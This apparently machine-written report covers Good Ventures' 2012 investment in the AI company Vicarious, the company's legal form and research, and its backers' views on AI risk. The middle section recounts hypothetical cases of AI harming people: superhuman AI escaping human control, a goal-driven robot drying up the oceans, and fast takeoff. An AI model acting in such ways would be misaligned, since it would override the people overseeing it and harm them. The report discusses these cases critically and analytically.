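# The 2012 Good Ventures investment in the AI company Vicarious

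## The company, the investors and the terms of the 2012 round

Vicarious was an artificial intelligence company in Union City, California, that wanted to use the computing principles of the human brain to write software that could learn and think like a person. On 21 August 2012 it announced a $15 million Series A, usually a young company's first large sale of shares. Dustin Moskovitz's for-profit investment firm, Good Ventures LLC, led the round. Vicarious (2012) also announced that Moskovitz, who had co-founded Facebook and then the work-management software company Asana, would join its board of directors.

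Four other investors took part. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm where Peter Thiel was a partner, and Open Field Capital were institutional investors. Steve Brown and Zarco Investment Group were angel investors, who back companies at an early stage, often before venture firms do. Vicarious itself listed Founders Fund among the participants and published a statement of support from Thiel.

Neither Vicarious nor Good Ventures published a valuation or disclosed how the five investors split the $15 million. As the lead investor, Good Ventures probably contributed the most, since lead investors normally negotiate the terms and put in the largest share. Good Ventures' own list of investments gives the same month and total for the deal, but not the fraction of Vicarious that the money bought.

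Moskovitz's tie to the company seems to have lasted. After the business was sold in 2022, Vicarious still listed him on its website under "Directors and Advisors", a heading that does not separate board members from advisers.

### The founders and their aim

Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious in 2010 and launched it in February 2011. George, the scientist of the two, had co-founded Numenta, an earlier brain-inspired AI company, while finishing a doctorate at Stanford, and had served as its chief technology officer. His co-founders there were Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, known for the handheld-computer makers Palm and Handspring. VentureBeat credited George with the idea of hierarchical temporal memory, a machine-learning model that imitates some structures of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles perception, language and spatial reasoning. Vator (2012) counted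 22 patents on brain circuits under his name.

Phoenix, one of Vicarious's two founders, had previously run Frogmetrics, a touchscreen analytics company that he co-founded through the Y Combinator start-up programme. He was then entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, a post that venture firms give to founders who are between companies, so the firm knew him before Vicarious existed.

Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of mental tasks that people can. Nearly all the AI of the time was narrow, built for one task. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015), Phoenix gave the examples of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, Apple's assistant Siri and Google's self-driving car. He told ZDNet that if Apple wanted Siri to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as Watson did,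 its engineers would more or less have to start again. Each system is good at its job because of code that people wrote for that job. A general system would learn the new task itself, and Phoenix wanted it to do so from the same sort of training data that a human gets.

Vicarious wanted to copy the brain's principles rather than simulate it cell by cell. Phoenix told ZDNet, for *The ghost in the machine*, that the company was looking for the "lift, thrust, and friction of intelligence". The comparison is with flight, where an engineer who understands lift can build an aeroplane without feathers. One principle the company took from neuroscience was feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. A feedforward system passes information in one direction only. Phoenix also wanted systems that learned by acting in the world rather than by looking through sets of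 labelled photographs.

The 2012 announcement described software that can "think and learn like a human" but did not use the term AGI. It listed robotics, medical image analysis and image search as likely applications. A commenter on the forum post *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M* guessed that Vicarious had a good narrow vision system and was not aiming at AGI. But according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012), the founders regarded their vision system, which ran on a design called the Recursive Cortical Network, as the first step towards "generally intelligent machines". In February 2011, George had said on Bloomberg television that the company would build a system that understands pictures and video, then let it interact with its surroundings and learn cause and effect, and then build higher reasoning on that knowledge. He expected the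 second stage to change robotics in about ten years, and "real human-like intelligence" to arrive within about fifteen if everything went well.

According to TechCrunch's report of the round, which the same forum post quotes at length, the founders planned to use the $15 million to expand research and development, and George estimated that commercial products were several years away. In 2011, the company said most of its costs were for researchers who could study the problem, run experiments and write the software.

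### The 2011 launch round

Good Ventures was new among the company's backers in August 2012, but Moskovitz had invested before. TechCrunch listed the investors at the February 2011 launch as Founders Fund, Moskovitz, Adam D'Angelo (Facebook's former chief technology officer and a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora), Felicis Ventures, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir. According to The Next Web, Founders Fund led that earlier round. Founders Fund and Moskovitz had therefore had about eighteen months to watch the research before they invested again in the Series A.

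In 2012 VentureBeat called the Series A the company's first round of institutional funding and found no record of earlier angel or seed money. It almost certainly missed the earlier investment, which the founders had discussed in a television interview on 14 February 2011. Bloomberg's *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems* (2012) is a reposted transcript of that interview. The man it lists as Scott Brown is most likely Phoenix, since Vicarious names only two founders. He declined to say exactly how much Thiel and the Facebook circle had invested, but put it at "less than $10 million".

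The most likely figure for the round before the Series A is about $5 million. Entrepreneur's *The Robots Are Coming*, an article on the company's 2014 round, put the previous two rounds at $20 million together, which leaves $5 million after subtracting the $15 million Series A. However, it dated both rounds to 2012, so it had at least one detail wrong. The entry *Vicarious* in an undated start-up database on a Spanish government site also lists a $5.0 million early round before the $15 million one. Neither gives a source, and both may well rely on the same one. The only figure from someone involved at the time is the founder's upper limit of $10 million.

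### Where a profit would have gone

Good Ventures is the name of two separate corporations, both created in 2012, and only one of them bought shares in Vicarious. The Good Ventures Foundation is a private charitable foundation that Moskovitz created and Cari Tuna, then his fiancée, led as president. Good Ventures LLC is a for-profit firm that, according to Good Ventures, donates its net earnings to the Foundation. The pledge in the 2012 announcement was that the LLC would donate "all of its earnings".

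Suppose the LLC had put $10 million into Vicarious and later sold its shares for $30 million (both figures are invented). Under the pledge, the LLC would owe the Foundation the $20 million gain, minus its costs and any tax, and the Foundation could spend that money on grants. The pledge as worded would not cover the original $10 million, which is capital rather than earnings, so the LLC could reinvest it. If the shares lost value, the LLC would have nothing to pass on.

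Moskovitz had invested in Vicarious himself in 2011, before the LLC existed. Vicarious and Good Ventures did not say in 2012 whether he had since transferred his shares to the LLC. If he kept them in his own name, the LLC's promise did not cover them.

The Vicarious money was not a grant, since a grant gives the donor no shares and no claim on a later sale. The Foundation's tax filings agree with the announcement on this point. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows contributions of $28.6 million, expenses of $90,490 and no charitable disbursements for the year to June 2013, which includes August 2012. Those figures rule out a grant from the Foundation to Vicarious in that year. They do not rule out a purchase of shares by the Foundation, since an ordinary investment is not a disbursement, but both parties to the deal name the LLC as the investor. Good Ventures also lists the two entities'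 investments separately, crediting the LLC with the Vicarious deal and the Foundation with a 2020 investment in Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based meat.

The LLC also does not appear to be a subsidiary of the Foundation. In its *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023, the Foundation reported owning no controlled entity, which broadly means an organization in which it holds more than a half interest. Tuna and Moskovitz were both directors of the Foundation that year. The link between the two corporations is therefore the people who run them and the pledge those people made.

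### A for-profit company with a stated purpose

Vicarious had an unusual legal form. The announcement named it as Vicarious FPC Inc, and FPC stands for flexible purpose corporation. California first allowed this type of company on 1 January 2012, under a law that Governor Jerry Brown signed on 9 October 2011. Vicarious was founded in 2010, so it must have taken on the new form in the months before the Series A.

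A flexible purpose corporation sells shares and pays out profits like any other company, but its directors are legally protected if they also pursue another purpose. The form addresses the limits of nonprofits and ordinary for-profit companies, which *California's Flexible Purpose Corporation* (Clarke, 2012) describes as opposite ends of a spectrum. A nonprofit must serve public purposes and may not distribute profits to private owners, which makes it hard to raise capital. A for-profit company can raise as much as investors will give it, but its directors owe a duty to the shareholders and risk a lawsuit if they put the public good ahead of the owners' wealth.

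Gibson Dunn's *California Adopts Two New Corporate Forms to Advance Social Benefits* (2011) gives the fullest account of the original rules. The law firm's attorneys had helped draft the bill. The company writes a "special purpose" into its articles of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The purpose can be any charitable or public activity that a nonprofit public benefit corporation could carry out, or it can be to increase the good effects, or reduce the bad effects, of the company's activities on its employees, suppliers, customers, creditors, the community and society, or the environment. The drafters kept the list broad so that shareholders could choose an aim without asking whether outsiders thought it worthy.

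At the time, the law provided that directors "may consider" the special purpose, along with the company's prospects and the interests of shareholders, and give each factor the weight they thought it deserved. They could ignore the purpose without breaking any rule, and members of the public could not sue the company for failing to pursue it. California's benefit corporation, a rival form that became available on the same day, was stricter. Its directors had to consider a list of outside interests, and the company had to measure itself against a third party's standard.

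The main checks on a flexible purpose corporation were reporting requirements and shareholder votes. Each year the board had to send shareholders, and post publicly, a report on its objectives under the special purpose, what it had done towards them, what it had spent and how it measured the results. It also had to report certain events as they happened, such as a decision to stop pursuing the purpose. But a company with fewer than 100 shareholders could vote to waive these reports, and a start-up with a handful of backers would qualify. The voting rules were harder to get around. The board needed the approval of two-thirds of every class of shares to change the special purpose materially, to turn into an ordinary corporation, or to merge into a company without the same purpose.

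On 1 January 2015, California tightened the rules for flexible purpose corporations and renamed them "social purpose corporations", according to the law firm Adler & Colvin. Directors now had to consider the company's stated purpose, although they still decided how relevant it was, and the waiver for companies with fewer than 100 shareholders ended. Existing companies became social purpose corporations automatically, without having to amend their articles. Vicarious apparently kept its name. The Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2022), a pension filing that the company submitted in September 2023, still lists it as "Vicarious FPC, Inc."

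A flexible purpose corporation (FPC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, and California taxes it as one. If Vicarious had been a nonprofit, Good Ventures LLC could not have bought shares in it, and there would have been no earnings to promise to the Foundation. The unfamiliar initials misled at least one reporter, who wrote in ZDNet that investors had put $70 million into Vicarious "despite the fact the company isn't registered as a for-profit".

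The special purpose Vicarious chose is unknown. The articles of incorporation would state it, but no copy has been found in public sources, including the 2012 announcement and Good Ventures' entry for the deal. The company's statements about improving human life don't establish the purpose, because only the wording in the articles had legal effect. That wording could have been as broad as benefit to society or as narrow as the welfare of the company's own employees. Any annual reports Vicarious published after the waiver ended in 2015 would also have had to describe its objectives under the purpose.

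## Why the investors backed a company trying to build general AI

Moskovitz, Tuna and Thiel each gave a short statement when Vicarious announced the Series A in August 2012, praising what the technology might do and the people building it. None of them mentioned profit or a danger from AI. That is weak evidence of what they thought in private, since companies publish funding announcements partly to attract recruits and later investors. A class on AI that Thiel taught at Stanford that spring, with a Vicarious founder as a guest, is a better source for his views.

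### The statements of August 2012

Moskovitz stressed how widely the benefits might spread, saying the technology had the "potential to improve all lives and revolutionize every industry" and that even the "intermediate technologies" on the way to AI would be "immensely impactful". Those technologies made the investment less risky. Even if general AI took fifty years or never came, a program that could judge whether a tumour on a medical slide was cancerous would help patients, and hospitals would pay for it. Moskovitz's statement discussed only benefits, not financial returns or safety. But returns and benefits were hard to separate for Good Ventures LLC, because it had pledged its earnings to the Foundation.

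Tuna came closer to expressing a concern about safety. "It's essential that the right people bring this technology into the world," she said, which implies that the wrong people could do it badly. She didn't say whether they might build something they could not control, use it to hurt others, or keep the gains for themselves. She then said that the founders, Phoenix and George, "share our mission to help humanity thrive". That is the Good Ventures Foundation's mission, and Phoenix used the same phrase when he described his vision to TechCrunch. She probably meant that the motives of whoever builds a powerful technology matter a great deal, which could reflect a worry about safety or just be a compliment to the founders.

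Thiel said the least about his reasons. He said that Vicarious was bringing closer "a future where computers perceive, imagine, and reason just like humans", and that Founders Fund was proud to support it. He seems to have taken it for granted that this future was worth having. TechCrunch's reporter wrote that Thiel and Good Ventures had a "natural affinity" for founders with large ambitions, in the passage quoted in *[LINK] Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, and pointed to Thiel's public complaints about a lack of transformative innovation.

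Phoenix also described his backers' motives, though he had an interest in making them sound high-minded. In a February 2011 interview on Bloomberg TV, the presenter asked whether having so many Facebook investors meant that the software had a use at Facebook. The founder listed as Scott Brown agreed, because Facebook was then the world's largest photo-sharing site and software could work out what its users' pictures showed. But he doubted that they had invested for that reason, and said they had a passion for technology that could bring about large changes. George added that five or ten years earlier, investors would have turned away a company like theirs.

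The backers also accepted terms that most venture investors would dislike. Phoenix told the World Economic Forum in 2015 that most venture capitalists fund a start-up for twelve months at a time, while Vicarious could plan ten or more years ahead. A year later, *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel* (High, 2016) reported that the company had chosen to put social good before investor returns. As a flexible purpose corporation, it could already have done so in 2012, so the Series A investors bought their shares knowing that profit might not come first. They could still have hoped for an enormous profit, since George had told Bloomberg TV that the technology would be bigger than the internet.

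### Thiel's class on AI

Thiel taught a course on start-ups at Stanford in the spring of 2012, and Blake Masters published essays based on his notes from it. Class 17, "Deep Thought", was about AI. Masters warned in *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel's CS183* (2012) that the text was not a transcript, so the wording may be his rather than the speakers'.

According to the notes, Thiel took the danger seriously. He argued that people wrongly picture AI as slightly cleverer than Einstein, when the scale might go very much higher. A mouse might find it easier to understand relativity than a person would to understand such a machine. He then asked whether people could live alongside it by trading with it. In David Ricardo's theory of trade, two countries both gain if each specialises in what it does relatively well, and people and computers might divide work in the same way. Thiel doubted that this would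 hold if the machine were 3,000 times better than people at everything, since people do not trade with monkeys or mice. (In Ricardo's model there are gains from trade however wide the gap is, so Thiel's point must be that the stronger side might not find them worth the trouble.)

Thiel's larger worry was control. Most inventions keep giving people more power over the world. He said AI would do the same until it became superhuman, and then people would "lose control altogether".

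In the same class he argued for investing in AI by comparing it with biotechnology, the fashionable choice. He found three advantages. Engineers had more freedom, because they could design software from scratch while biologists had to work with what evolution had left them. AI was also almost unregulated. A new drug took ten years and $1.3 billion, whereas an AI project might cost a million dollars or a few million, and nobody would come after a person who built one in a basement. Finally, AI was unpopular. At a venture capital event the week before, the whole audience had agreed with his prediction that biology would become an information science, and the unanimity made him nervous. Decades of disappointment had driven people away from AI, which could be good for anyone still willing to work on it. He conceded that it might be too early.

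Thiel's argument is the clearest that any of the backers made about returns. It concerns AI in general, and he did not offer it as the reason for Founders Fund's investment in Vicarious, but the firm had already put money into the company and would do so again within months. The argument is also in tension with his fears about control, because the absence of regulators, which he counted as an advantage for investors, meant that no public authority would check whether a project was getting out of hand.

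The notes list the Vicarious guest as "D. Scott Brown, co-founder of Vicarious". He was almost certainly Phoenix, who also seems to be the Scott Brown in the Bloomberg interview. The first initial matches, and the guest compared the company's method with the study of flight, as Phoenix later did for ZDNet. A change of surname would explain the difference.

Thiel asked his guests how dangerous the technology was. Phoenix replied that intelligence is separate from moral judgement, so an AI might predict events accurately without having a view on whether they were good or bad. He said people often assume that anything intelligent must also want things, but "intelligence without volition is just information". In his view, an AI could be an oracle, a system that only answers questions, which would make it a neutral tool, as good or bad as its user.

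This argument is weakest in assuming that the system would stay an oracle. George planned for the vision system to later act in the world, and robotics was one of its intended uses. A robot has to choose actions in pursuit of some goal, and if it has no moral sense, that goal may ignore people. Another guest, Eric Jonas of the data-analysis start-up Prior Knowledge, had just raised this possibility. He said a simulated human mind "wouldn't care about human welfare" and could be malevolent, though he thought the limits of computation might restrain it. He worried about it more for the next generation than for his own.

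Thiel then suggested to them that they both expected things to work out. Phoenix agreed, but said the company should treat its work with "the reverence you'd give to building bombs or super-viruses". He thought a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves too fast for people to respond, was unlikely. His example of one was Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. He expected large gains in a few areas, then a period in which society adjusted, then more gains. Jonas added that an AI built by people would not necessarily be able to build a great AI itself.

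Phoenix gave no reason for expecting the gains to come slowly enough for society to adjust, and he described no precautions as serious as the comparison with bombs would call for. Bob McGrew of Palantir, the third guest, was more concrete, but he was discussing a less ambitious technology, software to help human analysts. He said Palantir worked with privacy lawyers and civil liberties advocates to design safeguards.

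Thiel wondered whether AI was a science project without applications. Phoenix answered that many of the steps towards AI would be valuable in themselves. Software that could recognise any object would be worth a lot, so the company could raise money for that milestone instead of asking for open-ended funding with a yes-or-no result fifteen years later. Moskovitz's remark about intermediate technologies follows the same reasoning, and he may well have heard it from Phoenix. Phoenix also thought the first good image-recognition service could keep its lead, because more customers would bring more data, which would improve the service.

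### The objection on LessWrong

On LessWrong, a forum whose members had long debated the risks of advanced AI, one member responded to news of the Series A by asking how Thiel reconciled his investment with his support for the Singularity Institute. That nonprofit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that a self-improving AI could be catastrophic unless its designers first worked out how to give it safe goals. Thiel was therefore funding both a company trying to build human-level AI and a nonprofit that thought the safety problem had to be solved first. If Vicarious succeeded even partly, the institute would have less time to solve that problem.

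The replies were guesses. Perhaps Thiel had not reconciled backing Vicarious with supporting the institute. Perhaps he expected little risk from Vicarious and some good effects, or thought the institute would be ready in time. He might have supported the institute as a hedge, or because its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was his friend. One commenter supposed that he was rich enough to give a million here and there to whatever interested him.

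The hedge is less convincing than it sounds. An ordinary hedge pays out when the main bet goes wrong, but the institute could help only if it finished its research before anyone needed it. Faster progress at Vicarious would make the institute less likely to finish in time.

Another suggestion was that Thiel trusted himself to notice when the work became risky, and that shares gave him influence over the company's direction. Elon Musk later gave a similar reason for his own investment, saying he wanted to keep an eye on AI. It is doubtful how much influence Thiel had. According to the announcement, the new board seat went to Moskovitz, and a shareholder in one company has no power over its competitors.

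Another guess was that Thiel valued the institute's work as preparation and thought general AI was a long way off. This fits the Stanford notes fairly well, since he told the class that it might be too early for AI and that the timing was very hard to know. The notes rule out the simplest defence, that he had never thought about the danger, but they don't show which of the other explanations is right.

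### The founders' later views on safety

By 2015 the risk from AI was making headlines, and Phoenix was playing it down. He told the World Economic Forum that it was good for scientists to study the dangers, as others study asteroids and viruses, but that AI research did not deserve to be singled out. He said stories about AI rapidly becoming self-aware were for now "just stories", and he did not think progress would catch the industry by surprise. He told ZDNet that developers should test any new technology to make sure it is safe and behaves as they expect. He said AI might need more safety work in the future, "but the research is at a really early stage now".

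A reasonable argument for this is that nobody knew what a general AI would look like, so detailed work on controlling one might have been wasted. But the argument works only if people can tell when the early stage is over, and if safety research then takes less time than the remaining work on the AI. Phoenix defended neither assumption. George's hopeful 2011 estimate of fifteen years left little time to build a research field from almost nothing.

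George (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’*, gave a different reason not to worry. He imagined a robot that is told to dry up a spill and goes on to dry up the oceans. A machine clever enough to do that, he argued, would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why it would be a problem. This is hard to reconcile with what Phoenix had said at Stanford. If intelligence and moral judgement are separate, a machine could understand that people want to keep the oceans and still dry them up. George's argument depends on the robot's understanding changing what it does, and he did not explain why it would.

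He took some concerns seriously. He supported government help for workers who lost their jobs to robots, and said Vicarious had contributed to an open letter and a research document on subjects such as the law on self-driving cars and methods for verifying software. The letter was probably the one the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015.

### The later money for OpenAI and Anthropic

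Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, helped to give about $1 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute for research on reducing AI risk. They later backed two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, citing safety among their reasons. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its stated priority. OpenAI received a grant in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, the couple's grant-making organization, which is now called Coefficient Giving. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion the organization has given away.

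| | Vicarious, 2012 | OpenAI, 2017 | Anthropic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Shares, through Good Ventures LLC | Grant from Open Philanthropy | Shares |
| Sum | Undisclosed part of a $15 million round | $30 million over three years | Part of a $124 million round |
| Stated reason | Broad benefit, and the "right people" | A say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance | "To promote safety" |
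| Board role | Moskovitz, director | Holden Karnofsky, head of Open Philanthropy, director | Moskovitz, observer without a vote |

Of Vicarious, Anthropic and OpenAI, Vicarious is the only one the couple did not give a safety reason for backing at the time. Yet Moskovitz had more formal power there than at Anthropic, because he could vote on Vicarious's decisions as a director but could only attend Anthropic's board meetings as an observer. His vote gave him a way to steer Vicarious away from danger, if he wanted to. The OpenAI grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky but no shares, and the couple own no stake in OpenAI.

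Tuna's remark about the right people looks more like a safety argument when read alongside the Anthropic investment. Both rest on the idea that someone will build powerful AI, so it is better to back careful builders. Tuna may have seen it that way in 2012, but the statement about Anthropic is poor evidence of what she or Moskovitz believed then. It dates from November 2026, after they had funded work on AI risk for years.

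The couple's Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million in 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year, which recalls the pledge behind Good Ventures LLC. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the company's value at a record $1.5 trillion. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quoted a New York Times report from the same day that Moskovitz's investment was likely to be worth billions. The newspaper also reported that he had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more commercial, and that he now worried that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too fast for society to control.

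## What the research produced and how it was judged

When Good Ventures invested in August 2012, Vicarious's most developed work was its vision system, the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN). The company announced its first big result with RCN in October 2013 and published the full design in the journal *Science* four years later. Its researchers also wrote papers about acting on what a system sees, one using a video game and another using robots. Throughout, they worked from the hypothesis that a system with the right built-in assumptions would learn from little data and keep working when conditions changed.

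### How RCN recognises an object

RCN is a generative model, which means it describes how objects produce an image. The program recognises objects by working backwards from an image to the objects that would best explain it.

The model separates an object's outline from its surface. One part of the network represents contours, and another represents the surface as a grid of patches, each with its own appearance. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025), in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, give the rule that connects the two. Take two neighbouring patches with appearances *a* and *b*. Each combination gets a score, and a higher score means a more plausible image:

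- 0 if *a* and *b* are the same and no edge runs between them
- −*c* if they differ and an edge runs between them (*c* is a positive number)
- −∞ in every other case

A smooth stretch of surface therefore incurs no penalty, while a change of colour needs an edge to account for it, and each edge adds a penalty. The rule doesn't depend on which colours the patches have, so the model can recognise a shape whatever its surface looks like. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, point out that people can do this too, recognising a chair made of ice the first time they see one.

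The contours form a hierarchy. Short line segments at the bottom combine into corners, and corners combine into whole objects such as a square. Different objects share parts, so the model can reuse a corner it learned from one letter in another. Between the layers are "pools", each of which selects one of several slightly different versions of the same feature, so the model can recognize a letter A whose left leg sits further out than usual.

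If the choice in each pool were independent, the pieces of a line could separate until no outline remained. RCN prevents this with sideways links between neighbouring pools, which allow only compatible choices. If one segment shifts left, the next must shift with it.

The last step is to search for the best explanation. A few strokes in a distorted word may look like an "m" when "un" fits the whole word better. The program first works up the hierarchy and proposes every letter that has some support, including the "m". It then works back down to check how well each proposed letter accounts for the strokes, and the letters compete to explain them. It repeats these passes until it settles on a consistent reading.

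This competition is called "explaining away". George gave an example in *Dileep George*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. You learn that your burglar alarm has gone off and drive home expecting a burglar, then hear on the radio that there was an earthquake nearby. A burglary is now less likely, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm.

A small calculation shows the same thing in an image. Suppose the image has three dots. Pattern A would produce the first two, pattern C the last two, and pattern B all three. Suppose each pattern has a one in ten chance of being present (an invented figure). The probability of B alone is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the probability of A and C without B is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. B alone is nine times as likely, so the program should drop A and C, even though each fits its own two dots perfectly.

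A real image has far too many variables to compare every combination like this. RCN instead uses belief propagation, which repeatedly passes messages between connected variables about how likely they are to be on or off. This method is not guaranteed to find the right answer in a network with loops, like RCN, but it often works well in practice.

### How RCN differs from hierarchical temporal memory and deep networks

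George's earlier model, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), already had a hierarchy and feedback. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) describes it as a tree of identical nodes. Each node stores patterns and the sequences in which they tend to occur, then sends the node above it a degree of certainty for each sequence. For example, if a vertical line drifts across the view, a node can learn that the line's successive positions belong together. Higher nodes cover larger areas and longer stretches of time.

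George and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the tree simplified the calculations but limited how well the model could represent several overlapping objects. In RCN, a stroke can link to several candidate letters, which then compete to explain it. RCN also added the sideways links and the split between contours and surfaces, but it dropped HTM's emphasis on time. RCN's main tests used still images, and in 2025 its designers still listed the use of timing as a possible extension.

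A deep network, by contrast, is a stack of layers of simple units. Training adjusts the connections between them until the network gives the right outputs for its training examples. The usual type for images at the time was the convolutional neural network (CNN). It has few built-in assumptions about objects, and once trained it passes information forward only. A CNN trained to name objects can do only that, whereas RCN can identify a letter, locate its edges, or infer what shape continues behind an obstruction.

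RCN's approach is limited because its assumptions have to suit the problem. George and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the more an algorithm assumes, the more easily it learns, but the fewer problems it can solve. They noted that a CNN can learn to classify QR codes, or even patterns of noise, which people find very hard, and took this as a sign that CNNs may lack human-like biases. It is also a sign that CNNs are useful for a wider range of problems.

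### The CAPTCHA results

The first public test of RCN was on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs. In October 2013, Vicarious (2013) announced "success rates up to 90%" on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. Researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve just 1% of them, because an attacker can keep trying.

It is not clear what the 90% measured. The comparison with the 1% threshold suggests whole CAPTCHAs, but other accounts of the announcement give 90% as the rate for single characters, after training on one style. A program that reads each character correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get a whole seven-character string right only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). To get about 66% of strings right, it would need to read about 94.3% of characters correctly. Comparing a character rate from one year with a string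 rate from another could therefore make an improved system look worse.

Luis von Ahn, a pioneer of CAPTCHAs and the founder of reCAPTCHA, which Google owned by then, said it was hard to be impressed because he saw such claims every few months and had counted about 50 since 2003. Even if Vicarious's figures were right, breaking CAPTCHAs was not very new. The method could have been new, but outsiders had no full description of it until 2017.

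Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was much harsher. He called the announcement "AI hype of the worst kind" and warned that hype had already killed AI four times. He thought CAPTCHAs were interesting only to spammers, and that researchers could easily claim success on a dataset they had made themselves.

George seems not to have answered LeCun by name, but Vicarious defended its choice of problem in *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017). It cited the writer and AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, who had said that the central problem in AI is to understand the letter A. People recognise an A in styles they have never seen, and a program that could do the same would need some understanding of what makes a letter an A. The company admitted that RCN was still far from this.

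The 2017 *Science* paper, "A generative vision model", went some way towards meeting LeCun's other objection. George and eleven co-authors described the model in full, tested it on four commercial types of CAPTCHA, and released a reference version of the code. They could train RCN on individual characters because the model could then combine them into strings by itself. According to Vicarious, a single model solved:

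| CAPTCHA type | Solved |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA | 66.6% |
| BotDetect | 64.4% |
| Yahoo | 57.4% |
| PayPal | 57.1% |

When the researchers tuned a model to one style, accuracy rose to as much as 90%. All of these results are far above the 1% threshold.

The case against deep networks was based on training data and robustness rather than the highest score. Vicarious reported that RCN was 300 times more data-efficient than its rivals on a test of reading text in photographs. The researchers also made CAPTCHAs with wider gaps between the letters. A CNN trained on ordinary CAPTCHAs did badly on these, while RCN still did well. A person would hardly notice the change, so the CNN had probably learned something about the layout of its training images as well as about letters.

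On accuracy alone, deep networks were ahead. Within months of Vicarious's 2013 announcement, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google had reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA, using far more data. *Going in circles is the way forward*, a 2020 review, therefore seems too generous in calling RCN the first vision algorithm to beat CAPTCHAs reliably and saying it surpassed the best performance of its time. The first claim may be defensible if one counts from the 2013 announcement, but the second is hard to defend for raw accuracy.

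*Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) independently supports the point about robustness. Its neural networks, trained on computer-generated CAPTCHAs, were fast and extremely accurate but brittle. Improving the program that generated the training images made them more robust. So the weakness Vicarious had found was real, but better training data could reduce it without a brain-inspired design.

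### Learning cause and effect in a video game

The next stage in George's 2011 plan was learning cause and effect. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt at this in Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

A schema is a small rule about cause and effect. A schema might predict that if the ball is touching a brick, the brick will disappear and the player will score. A schema applies only if all its conditions hold, and an event happens if any schema that predicts it applies. This lets the program plan backwards. It picks a future reward, finds a schema that would produce it, looks for ways to satisfy that schema's conditions, and continues until it reaches a move it can make now.

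The researchers compared Schema Networks with A3C, a leading deep learning method that learns by trial and error which moves bring rewards. They trained A3C on 200,000 frames of the standard game and Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. Then they changed the game and tested both without further training. The table gives the average scores when A3C received information about the objects as well as the image.

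| Change to the game | Schema Networks | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.42 | 11.10 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.22 | 8.00 |
| Target that reappears in random places | 21.38 | 6.88 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −0.11 | −17.52 |

The paddle result is the most striking, because a person would barely need to adjust. The comparison favoured A3C in one respect, since its scores come from the best two of five training attempts, while those for Schema Networks average all five. In another test, where hitting bricks of some colours lost points, Schema Networks scored 5.77 to A3C's 1.55, though the scores varied widely.

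All these variants had the same physics, however, so the experiment showed that the program could reuse rules it knew in a new layout, which is much less than learning a new kind of task. The game was also far simpler than the real world. Nothing in it happened by chance, and the program received the exact state of every object instead of working it out from the picture. The learning method required data in which the same situation never led to two different results. Kansky and colleagues acknowledged that the setting was simplified and planned to move on to continuous and unpredictable environments.

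### Teaching robots from pairs of pictures

In *Beyond imitation*, which appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2019, Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues (2018) turned to real objects. They wanted a robot to learn a task from before-and-after pictures, much as people follow diagrams to assemble flat-pack furniture. One pair might show scattered shapes, then the same shapes with the green ones stacked on the right.

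The system treats each idea as a short program, made of instructions such as moving its gaze, attending to objects of a certain colour, imagining an object, and moving a hand. To learn an idea, it searches for a program that turns every "before" picture into its "after" picture. It starts with the simplest programs, learns which instructions tend to follow one another, and uses this to guide the search for longer ones. A neural network predicts details, such as which colour an instruction should refer to.

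The researchers tested the system on 546 ideas, with a limit of 3 million attempted programs per search. With all the aids on, including a teacher who pointed to the right place in the picture, the system learned 535 of them, most from only a few examples. The learned programs worked on every test image, even with new backgrounds and different numbers of objects. In one case, the system learned to arrange small circles in a ring by placing a large imaginary circle and pushing the small ones against it.

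The system learned far fewer ideas with less guidance. When the neural network did not predict the details, it learned only 150 of the ideas. When the system used only how common each instruction was, and not the order of instructions, it learned at most 7 new ideas in a million attempts.

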